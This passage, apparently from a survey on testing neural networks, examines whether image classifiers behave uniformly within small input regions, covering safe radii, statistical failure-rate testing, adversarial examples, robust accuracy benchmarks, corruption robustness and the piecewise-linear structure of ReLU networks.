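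Running the network once gives the margin, but K is harder to find. Brau and colleagues explain that multiplying the constants of the individual layers takes little compute but typically gives a value far above the true one, which makes the safe radius needlessly small. A local constant that holds only within the ball is enough for the proof, as Leino and colleagues note, but it usually takes more work to compute.

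The radius also doesn't show whether the label is right. If the network is confidently wrong at x, it gives the same wrong label throughout the ball. The test has to establish that the label at x is correct, and the radius then extends that result to the neighbours. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) describes a similar method, which uses margins and Lipschitz constants to extend labels from checked points to unchecked ones and gives no label where these don't determine one.

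With a safe radius of 0.1, each passing test covers a cube with sides of 0.2. Five of these cubes fit along each side of the unit cube, so covering the unit cube in d dimensions takes 5ᵈ tests. No arrangement needs fewer, because each small cube has 1/5ᵈ of the unit cube's volume. This count ignores the fact that two scores may tie at a distance of exactly 0.1. The table shows how the count depends on the number of inputs and on K, with a margin of 4 for every test.

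| Number of inputs d | K = 40, radius 0.1 | K = 16, radius 0.25 | K = 8, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 64 | 1 |
| 784 (a 28 by 28 image) | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | about 10²³⁶ | 1 |

A tester could do this by hand for a network with two inputs, and a computer with an automatic oracle could do it for six, but it is impossible for even a small image. Making the network two and a half times smoother cuts the number of tests by a factor of more than 10^300, which still leaves far too many to run. At K = 8, one test in the centre covers the whole input space.

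The table is unfair to image classifiers in one respect. Most points of the 784-dimensional cube look like static, and a tester only cares about the tiny part that contains recognisable pictures. Learning theory has met the same problem. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the inputs into R regions such that the loss, a measure of error, varies by at most ε between a training example and any other input in its region. They prove that the average loss on n random training examples then differs from the expected loss on new inputs by at most

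ε + M · √((2R ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the largest possible loss. Even if the loss is constant within each region, so that ε = 0, the examples must greatly outnumber the regions. For six inputs and a safe radius of 0.1, the regions need sides of 0.1 instead of 0.2, since a random example rarely falls in the centre. That makes a million regions, and about 139 million examples to bring the second term down to 0.1 when M = 1 and δ = 0.05.

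*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) explains that Kawaguchi and colleagues later proved a bound that depends mainly on how many regions contain examples. Real pictures may fall into relatively few regions, which would make the average error easier to bound. A tester who wants to cover every picture in D gains less from this, because the available pictures do not show which other regions D overlaps.

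### A pedestrian in daylight

Specifications for image classifiers describe the world, in phrases such as "a pedestrian in daylight". The pictures that fit this phrase form a subdomain with one required label, but its shape is very different from that of a perturbation ball.

If a picture has a sharp edge between black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes at least one pixel from 0 to 1. The largest change in any pixel is then 1, which is the furthest apart two pictures can be. A ball around the original that is wide enough to include the shifted picture therefore includes every picture, with or without a pedestrian.

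The Euclidean distance has a similar problem. In a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the picture a distance of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. Erasing a distant pedestrian who covers 100 pixels, by changing each of them by 0.5, moves it only 0.5 × √100 = 5. The specification requires the label to stay the same after the brightening but to change after the erasure. A network that was robust over a ball wide enough to include the brighter picture would have to report a pedestrian even in the picture where the pedestrian had been erased.

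Pixel-level robustness is therefore desirable only at small distances, where it extends a passing test to slightly altered copies of the same photograph. Extending the result to a different pedestrian requires a further uniformity hypothesis about clothing, posture, lighting and everything else that may vary. Such features are hard to define in pixels. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a paper on testing networks against requirements, gives the example of a car being "in the same lane". A pixel-based definition would have to include solid, dashed and double lines, worn paint, curves, reflections and different kinds of light.

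In principle, the result about connected regions still applies. If the pictures of pedestrians in daylight formed a connected region and the network were robust at every one of them, one passing test would cover them all. But nobody can list these pictures or write down the region's border, and nobody knows if the region is connected. The tester also has to decide which changes count as small. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that the results of a robustness analysis depend strictly on the definitions of "small" and "perturbation", which people have to choose.

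### Failure rates without smoothness

The best reason to doubt that robustness is a precondition for testing neural networks is that one way of testing needs no smoothness. The tester estimates how often the network will fail in use, rather than trying to show that every input in D passes. This requires the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will receive in use.

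As in random testing of ordinary programs, N independent draws from the profile all pass with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ, where θ is the failure rate. Suppose the tester wants to rule out failure rates of p or more. If θ were at least p, the probability of N passes would be at most (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. After N tests without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. To show that the network fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs, the tester needs about 30,000 passing tests. "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were higher than this, such a clean result would occur at most one time in twenty.

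The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, the Lipschitz constant, or whether the failures are clustered or scattered. The same 30,000 tests are enough for a bus fare or a photograph, whereas covering the unit cube with balls would take about 10⁵⁴⁸ tests for a small image.

This approach is older than the current interest in neural networks. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) gives the same calculation for ordinary programs. For example, 45 tests without a failure give 90% confidence in a success rate of at least 95%. Hamlet then develops a related theory of random testing that doesn't use an operational profile. He writes that in this theory, the idea that all inputs in a subdomain should receive the same treatment seems irrelevant.

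Image classifiers also show that a low average error does not require uniform regions. Than and colleagues took 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, divided the inputs into 10,000 regions, and calculated upper bounds on each network's error rate. The bounds that use the worst case within regions were all between 1.33 and 1.53, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Their figures imply that for every network, more than 99% of the training images lay in regions with both correct and incorrect labels. The bounds that use averages within regions were all below 1, and the better of the two kinds ranged from 0.44 to 0.63. These bounds are loose, since the actual error rates were between 0.16 and 0.30, but they still limit the error rates of networks whose regions were plainly not uniform.

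Mangal and colleagues likewise object that robustness against the worst case is too strict when nobody is trying to fool the network, since a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. They propose "probabilistic robustness", which requires that for two inputs x and x′ drawn from the profile,

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

If two independently sampled inputs happen to be close, their outputs should almost always be close too. The paper describes an algorithm for checking this condition but reports no experiments. The condition is awkward to apply to photographs because two independently sampled photographs are hardly ever close to each other.

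The statistical approach therefore shows that tests of a non-robust network are not always worthless. The narrower argument about subdomains still holds, because it concerns a tester who deliberately picks one input and draws a conclusion about all the others in its subdomain. The 30,000 tests must be random, and they instead support a conclusion about how often the network fails. Someone must also judge whether each output is right, which for photographs usually means paying people to label them.

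The bound holds only for the profile the tester sampled. Hamlet notes that testers often do not know the profile, and that software commonly passes stringent tests under realistic conditions and then fails badly in live use. Kuwajima and colleagues add that the data a system receives in operation tend to change over time. Suppose rainy nights make up 1% of the profile for a driving system. The system could fail on 1 in 100 rainy-night inputs and still have an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If it moves to a place where half the driving happens on rainy nights, it could fail on 1 input in 200, fifty times the original bound.

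An attacker searches for inputs that make the network fail, rather than drawing them from the profile. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network's output becomes wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that such changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Random tests can therefore miss adversarial examples almost entirely, and a tiny failure rate under the profile offers no protection against an attacker.

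Testing also can't practically rule out very rare failures, which matters if each one could be a disaster. Ruling out a failure rate as low as the Pentium's, about one in nine billion random divisions, would take roughly 27 billion passing tests. For driving systems, Kuwajima and colleagues observe that field trials would have to be extremely long to capture rare events.

Hamlet's deeper objection is that statistical testing assumes a kind of uniformity, so that good behaviour in one area tells us something about another that is seldom used. This seems mistaken for the overall failure rate, since the derivation above uses only independent draws from a fixed profile, but it is right for any particular subdomain. Only about 300 of the 30,000 tests would fall on rainy nights, and 300 passes support a bound of just 1 in 100 there. A bound of 1 in 10,000 for rainy nights would take 30,000 tests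 on rainy nights alone, and the same bound for each of six subdomains would take 180,000. Only evidence of uniformity within the subdomains could reduce that number, which is why some reliability models combine the operational profile with checks of robustness in many small regions.

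## How uniform are image classifiers within small input regions?

Most measurements of how a network's label varies between neighbouring inputs concern image classifiers. The results depend heavily on the choice of neighbours. A network can classify almost every random neighbour of a photograph correctly and still misclassify one found by searching for errors. Blur or a change of file format can cause many errors without any search.

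### Searching for the worst neighbour

A tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) observed that arguments about how deep networks generalise relied on a consequence of this, namely that a network gives the correct label, with high probability, to everything in a small enough ball around a training image. This assumption is very nearly the uniformity hypothesis for a perturbation ball, and their main result was that it does not hold.

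"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) looks for the smallest change r to a picture x that makes a network give x + r a chosen wrong label l, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so the paper uses an optimiser that keeps r small while pushing the network towards l. This method found an adversarial example for every picture tried on every network studied, and people could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. It made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, label a variety of objects as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, where distortion is the square root of the mean squared change per pixel value. That is less than two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

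They also ran small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixels. One network with two hidden layers labelled every training image correctly, but adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 made it misclassify all of them. Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number from a bell curve to each pixel value, caused no errors at a distortion of 0.1 and a 5% error rate at 0.3. In Euclidean distance, the adversarial changes moved a picture by about 0.058 × √784 = 1.6, while the weaker noise moved it by 2.8, nearly twice as far.

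Szegedy and colleagues were surprised to find that other networks also misclassified some of the adversarial examples made for one network. Examples made for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with 100 units per layer, and examples made for the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate in the larger one. A new network would therefore pass most tests built from an old network's adversarial examples while still failing on other inputs close by, so testers have to search again for each network.

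### Robust accuracy

Later work turned this search into a standard measurement called robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack has searched the perturbation ball for a mistake. A typical attack calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, and moves each value a small step in that direction. It then trims any change that exceeds the limit and repeats.

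The most common limits cap the change to each colour value in an image. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, the limit is 8/255, or eight brightness steps per value. For ImageNet it is usually 4/255. The maintainers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, test networks at these sizes with AutoAttack, a set of attacks. According to the paper behind the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, a large study found that AutoAttack improved on almost all of the robustness evaluations in the original publications, so most defences were weaker than reported. Even a good attack can miss a failure, so robust accuracy is an upper limit on the share of images classified correctly throughout the ball. Showing that a ball contains no failures requires a proof.

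*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduces nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy unless they were trained for robustness. The paper uses weaker attacks for its main comparisons because most accuracies under AutoAttack are too low to compare usefully. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect, which matters for security but doesn't make the classifiers any more uniform within small input regions.

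The main remedy is adversarial training. At each step, an attack replaces the training image with the worst neighbour it can find, and the procedure then adjusts the weights to label that neighbour correctly. In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise the average over training images of

max { loss(f(x + δ), y) : no entry of δ exceeds ε in size }

where y is the correct label.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for recent image-text networks. It studies CLIP, an OpenAI network that learns to match pictures with captions and can then label a picture by finding the category name that fits it best. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP as their visual component. FARE and TeCoA are versions of CLIP that other researchers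 adversarially trained for a short time after its original training, while ΔCLIP is a network that Wang and colleagues trained adversarially from the start.

| Network | Data and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Passing tests with a known failure in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most robust on RobustBench | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% |
| most robust on RobustBench | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% |
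| CLIP | ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.6% | 0% | 100% |
| FARE | ImageNet, 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 50% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 43% |
| ΔCLIP | ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.8% | 60.0% | 20% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the first network labels 936 correctly, and the attack finds a mistake near 183 of those, or 20%. If the specification requires one label throughout each ball, the uniformity hypothesis is false for at least that share of the first network's passing tests and for all of ordinary CLIP's.

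ΔCLIP shows that a network of this kind can do much better, but adversarial training may not explain the whole difference, because ΔCLIP is also larger than the other three and was trained on more pictures. Robustness also depends on the pictures being tested, so a tester can't assume that a measurement on one set of photographs holds for another. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions, the share of misleading passes rises from 20% to 32% for ΔCLIP and from 43% to 67% for TeCoA.

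Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, from the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference, reports a robust accuracy of 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. If the perturbation limit was the usual 4/255, this is more than nine percentage points above the best result on the leaderboard.

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, while the most robust network reaches 93.6% on CIFAR-10. Part of the gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Testers therefore face a trade-off, since a robust network's passes are more informative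 but less frequent.

### More compute, and human performance

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap on CIFAR-10. They trained many networks of different sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, fitted formulas to the results, and used the formulas to choose the settings for a larger run. The network from that run reached 73.71% robust accuracy, three points above the earlier record for the same approach. The formulas predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with unlimited data and compute. Reaching that level with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

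To measure human performance on the same task, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered pictures that the network got wrong. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Much of the human error came from pictures in which the attack had changed what a person sees, so the missing 10% is partly due to flaws in the benchmark.

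The human figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from just three people, all of whom worked on the project, and the attack searched for changes that would fool the network rather than them. It still indicates that most of the network's failures are real, since the three people correctly labeled, on average, about 64% of the pictures that the network misclassified.

### How much of the ball fails

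Robust accuracy treats a ball with a single failing input like a ball in which half the inputs fail. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measured the failing share instead. For an input X drawn at random from the ball, let s(X) be the highest score of any rival category minus the score of the original label. The failing share is then

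I = Pr( s(X) ≥ 0 )

Estimating I by trying random inputs and counting the failures is impractical when I is very small. If I is 10⁻¹², it takes about a trillion tries to see one failure. Webb and colleagues adapted a method called multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. A typical run starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 1,000 that come closest to failing. It copies these until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes it out of the ball or further from failure than the level just reached. Then it repeats the selection. Each round narrows the search to about a tenth of what was left, so if failures become common after twelve rounds, I is about 10⁻¹².

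To check the method, they used a network with only six inputs, which predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 requirements for it, each covering a particular input region, and formal analysis had shown that the network violates 172 of them somewhere in the region. Random sampling missed the violation in 8 of these 172 cases, even with ten billion samples per requirement. Splitting found a violation in all 172 and was faster, typically taking about 3 seconds compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

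By the 3/N rule, ten billion passes in a region give 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10 billion of its inputs fail. In each of these eight cases, at least one input in the region still failed.

In larger networks, too, failures became rarer as the ball shrank. Webb and colleagues ran the method on networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories), the last with about two million weights. For one ordinarily trained digit network, they counted an image as robust if the failing share estimated by splitting was below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The network was already mostly robust in this sense to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, or 25 brightness steps. Further training with a method meant to guarantee robustness up to 0.1 reduced the failing share in balls of size 0.2. In balls of size 0.3, however, the share began to grow again after about 20 passes through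 the data, so good behaviour in one ball doesn't guarantee it in a larger ball around the same image.

### How far away the nearest failure is

Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, measured distance instead of volume. For each picture they looked for the critical distance, the largest change per pixel value that the network provably withstands. A verification program either proves that a ball contains no failure or finds one, and by trying balls of different sizes they could usually narrow the critical distance to an interval of 0.002. A robustness distribution is the collection of these distances over many pictures. It gives the robust accuracy at any ball size, rather than only at one chosen beforehand.

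The choice of size can change which network looks better. The table compares two of their digit networks.

| Largest change per pixel value | Robust accuracy, mnist-net | Robust accuracy, mnist_relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 (3 brightness steps) | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.04 (10 brightness steps) | 40.4% | 71.9% |

A tester who measured only at 0.012 would slightly prefer the first network. But at 0.04, the first network has a failing neighbour for more than half the pictures, and the second network performs much better.

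Bosman and colleagues also found that the distances differ significantly between digits, even within the same network. The images easiest to disturb for one network were not always the easiest for another. No single radius therefore suits all subdomains, and a radius chosen for one network may be wrong for its successor.

Together with Webb's results, these numbers indicate that failing inputs can lie very close to an image and still fill little of the region around it. Bosman's two networks had failing inputs within 0.04 of many digits, while in Webb's network the share of inputs that failed was mostly negligible even within 0.1. The networks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast within one network.

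### Why a failure can be close but rare

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains with a short calculation why this is not paradoxical in high dimensions. Suppose the network labels a picture correctly, and the boundary beyond which it is wrong is flat. Let d be the Euclidean distance from the picture to that boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of the n input values.

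Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry the picture across it. For independent Gaussian noise, the component in any one direction is itself a bell-curve variable with standard deviation s, however many inputs there are. The picture crosses the wall when this component exceeds d, so the error rate is

p = 1 − Φ(d/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

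d = s · Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

With s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the wall is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer. Its squared length is the sum of n squares that average s² each, so its typical length is s√n. ImageNet networks commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 150,528 and the typical length is 0.1 × 388, or about 39.

The noise therefore moves the image about 170 times as far as the nearest failure, yet the label stays correct 99 times out of 100. Nearly all of this movement runs along the decision boundary, whereas an attacker can move directly toward it. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, Ford and colleagues put the typical length of the noise at 5.54, which is still more than 20 times the distance to the nearest failure.

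The same reasoning indicates how small a share of a standard test ball may fail. Suppose the decision boundary is 0.23 away and depends about equally on all 150,528 input values. An attacker who can change each value by up to 4/255 can move 4/255 × 388 = 6.1 towards the boundary, so less than 4% of the permitted change is enough to reach it. A random point in the same ball shifts each value independently by between −4/255 and 4/255, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The boundary is then nearly 26 standard deviations away, and the failing share is about 10⁻¹⁴⁵. This ball would count as a failure under robust accuracy, but no feasible amount of random sampling would find a failing point in it.

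### Do real networks follow the formula?

The borders of a real network are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate, calculated how far away a flat border would be, and compared this distance with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient-based search could find. The two distances were close for most pictures. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with errors further away than predicted.

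For an individual picture, errors can be much closer than the formula predicts. With noise of s = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula puts the border with "miniature poodle" at a distance of about 0.25, and a search for an image with that label found one at 0.19. But a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, where the network labelled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur.

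Testers can still use the formula to get a first estimate from a few thousand runs, without an attack. They can raise the noise until about 1 in 100 copies of a picture fails, then multiply s by 2.33. The panda example shows that the result may be too optimistic, so it does not establish a safe radius.

A related theorem holds for any shape of border. If noise of size s around a picture causes errors at a rate p below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies have an error within s · Φ⁻¹(1 − p). For a given error rate, no border keeps the errors farther away than a flat one. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the original picture, but it still sets a demanding standard. If s is 0.1, the error rate in noise must be below about 3 in 10 million for the typical noisy copy to have no error within 0.5.

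Networks of the time fell far short of this. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 images (s = 0.15), and it labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

### Shifts, blur and file formats

In use, pictures mostly change because the camera moves, the light changes, or software compresses the file, not because of Gaussian noise or an attacker. Researchers documented in the late 2010s that these changes also cause errors. Ford and colleagues cite Azulay and Weiss, who found in 2018 that networks lack robustness to random shifts of the picture. A shift can fall outside any useful ball of pixel changes, so robust accuracy does not measure how networks respond to it.

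In the same year, Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, the standard test for ordinary image damage. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and altered contrast, at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues used it to test Inception v3, an ImageNet network from 2015. The network's accuracy, averaged over the severities, was 68.6% on pictures with altered brightness but 26.4% on pictures blurred as if by frosted glass.

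They also found that JPEG compression can change a network's labels for noisy pictures. The published ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, and saving a picture in this format changes it slightly, in a way people can hardly see. A version of Inception v3 that they had trained on noise was right on 57% of the pictures with the heaviest noise when they added the noise themselves, but on only 10% of the published files. It labelled one picture a space shuttle with 99% confidence before compression and a submarine with 52% confidence afterwards. An everyday operation therefore moved many pictures across a border between classes, without anyone searching for a change that would do so. These pictures were already very noisy, however, and the result does not show that compression does the same to clean ones.

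Training against one kind of change may not help with another. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made a network better at handling blur and noise but worse at handling fog and contrast changes. On the most severe contrast changes, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinarily trained network.

Newer networks handle corrupted images better, though far from perfectly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists ImageNet-C results for many networks, apparently as failure rates.

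| Network and training data | Mildest severity | Harshest severity | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE, ImageNet | 30.3% | 81.7% | 56.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B-16, DFN-2B | 12.1% | 57.7% | 33.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14, DFN-2B | 6.7% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| CLIP ViT-H-14, DFN-5B | 6.4% | 39.3% | 20.3% |

The second and third networks were trained on the same data, and the larger one fails about a third less often. The fourth is larger still and was trained on more data, but it fails only slightly less often than the third. At the highest severity, it fails on nearly two in five images.

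### What one passing test is worth

Attacks find a misclassified input near almost every image that an ordinary network labels correctly, and near about a fifth of those that the most robust networks label correctly. So a tester who needs the strict uniformity hypothesis, for instance because attackers may choose the inputs, can't assume it holds even within a small ball of pixel changes.

The noise results support a weaker claim. Suppose a share q of a ball fails, the tester draws one random input from it, and a user later supplies another. The test passes and the user's input fails with probability

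q(1 − q)

The passing test misleads in this way about one time in a hundred if q is 1%, and never in practice if q is 10⁻¹⁴⁵, although the ball is not uniform. Webb and colleagues likewise consider the distance to the nearest failure more important when there is an effective adversary, and the failing share more useful when inputs arise by chance.

The value of q has to come from the ball in question, because very different situations can produce the same average over many balls. Suppose that 1% of all inputs in 1,000 equally large balls fail. If ten balls fail completely and the rest have no failures, every ball is homogeneous and one test per ball identifies all the failures. If instead 1% of each ball fails, one test per ball finds about ten failures, and the roughly 990 balls that passed also contain failing inputs. Webb's measurements, and those of Ford and colleagues in noise, are for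 individual images, so they can be used to distinguish these cases.

The failure rates on ImageNet-C are averages over pictures, so they do not give q for any single picture, but they are relevant to the larger subdomains that specifications describe. If "a pedestrian" covers both clear and foggy pictures, the tester has to include foggy ones in the test set, because a pass on a clear picture is only weak evidence that the classifier will pass on a foggy one.

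## Is strong nonlinearity the reason?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that these failures occur because neural networks are too linear. A common explanation is that networks are highly nonlinear, and the paper reports that early speculation also blamed extreme nonlinearity. A linear score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so it changes at the same rate everywhere. A strongly nonlinear score could rise and fall many times between two similar pictures.

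The dispute involves steepness and curvature, which are easy to confuse. Steepness is how fast a score changes as the input changes, and the Lipschitz constant is its largest value. Curvature is how much the slope varies across inputs. A linear score has no curvature but can be very steep.

### Linear pieces and program paths

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). A unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise, and the list of which units are on is called the activation pattern. While the pattern stays the same, the units that are on output z and the others output 0, so each of the network's scores is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with one piece for each pattern that occurs. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks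 Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region.

An activation pattern resembles a path through a program, with each unit acting as an if-statement. But the scores do not jump at the border between two pieces; only their slope changes. The label can also change inside a piece, wherever a different score becomes the highest, so inputs that share a pattern need not form a homogeneous subdomain. Still, if two inputs in the same piece get the same label, so does every input on the line segment between them, because the difference between two linear scores cannot be positive at both ends of a segment and negative in the middle.

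### How many pieces there are

A small example shows how layers can multiply the pieces. Take a single input x between 0 and 1 and the function

t(x) = 2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − ½)

The function uses two units, and its output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into the same function gives two peaks and four pieces. Ten such layers, with 20 units in all, give 1,024 pieces. If a classifier compared the final output with ½, its label would switch 1,024 times as x went from 0 to 1. A single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces.

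*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) uses this kind of folding to prove that the largest possible number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. The number cannot exceed 2ᴺ for N units, since each unit has two states. These results describe what well-chosen weights can achieve. Montúfar and colleagues note that random weights have some chance of producing as many pieces, but it may be very small.

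Hanin and Rolnick counted the pieces in networks they had trained. For a network with three layers of 32 units, the general upper bound is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Along a line through the input space, they found roughly 96 pieces, about one per unit. In a plane, their theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 pieces for an untrained network of this size. Training the network to memorise random labels for random points raised the count by only a small factor, although more pieces would have made that task easier.

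This is good evidence that training does not produce anything like the folded example, but only for lines and planes. With 784 inputs and 96 units, the theorem in the same paper gives no limit below 2⁹⁶, and a single layer of 96 units in general position produces that many pieces. A network can therefore look simple on every line and plane a researcher examines and still have far more pieces than anyone could test.

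The pieces are also small. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023), summarising a result by Hanin and Rolnick, puts the typical distance from an input to the nearest border between pieces at about one divided by the number of units. Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that this distance stayed roughly constant while networks trained on handwritten digits. If the rule held for a network with 100,000 units, the nearest border would be about 0.00001 away, while changing one pixel by a single brightness step moves a picture by 0.004. Almost any visible change would then cross into other pieces. Most such changes don't change the label, so crossing a border usually matters little.

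Much longer training may reduce the number of pieces near the training data. Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found that this number drops long after accuracy has levelled off, and that robustness rises at the same time. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same pattern in a digit network and two small language models, though with very small perturbations. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, offer a partial explanation by proving that the density of borders between pieces near the data limits how much the output can vary there. Few borders therefore imply little variation, but the output may also vary little where there are many borders, because the slope may hardly change from one piece to the next.

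### A linear function can be sensitive too

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a single weighted sum. If an attacker adds a change η to the input x, the score becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose the attacker can change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, this raises the score by ε · m · n.

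With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the attack moves the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. An input whose score is 0.5 above the border would therefore fail under the attack, while random changes would typically have to be about 16 times larger to move it to the border. Ford and colleagues calculated this effect for a flat border, so it does not require curvature.

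Having many inputs does not by itself make a linear classifier fragile. Suppose a typical input in this example differs from the border by 0.1 in every entry, always in the direction the weights favour. Its score is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 away from the border, so a shift of 1.0 is harmless. Useful differences between pictures add up over many inputs, just as the attacker's changes do. The linear explanation works only if the margin is small compared with the sum of the weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic doesn't show why training would produce a margin that small.

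"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" shows that even a linear classifier can be fooled. One that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when each pixel was changed by 0.25 in the worst direction. People can still read such digits easily. The same attack also worked on deep networks, in a single step based on the slope at the original picture. Such a step would often miss if the slope changed wildly along the way. For one digit followed in this direction, the scores visibly changed in straight segments, and the label stayed wrong over a long stretch.

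Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples lie in broad, continuous regions rather than scattered pockets. The failure regions that Bishop plotted for the reactor programs were also continuous. But a region that is broad along one direction can still occupy a negligible share of a ball with hundreds of dimensions, so continuity helps a random tester much less with neural networks than it did with Bishop's programs.

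The linear account also helps explain why different networks make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier on digits that had fooled a deep network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is more strongly nonlinear and responds only near particular points, matched the deep network's wrong label 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. It misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered to fool it, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, it also coped poorly with ordinary variation in the input.

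### Evidence from curvature

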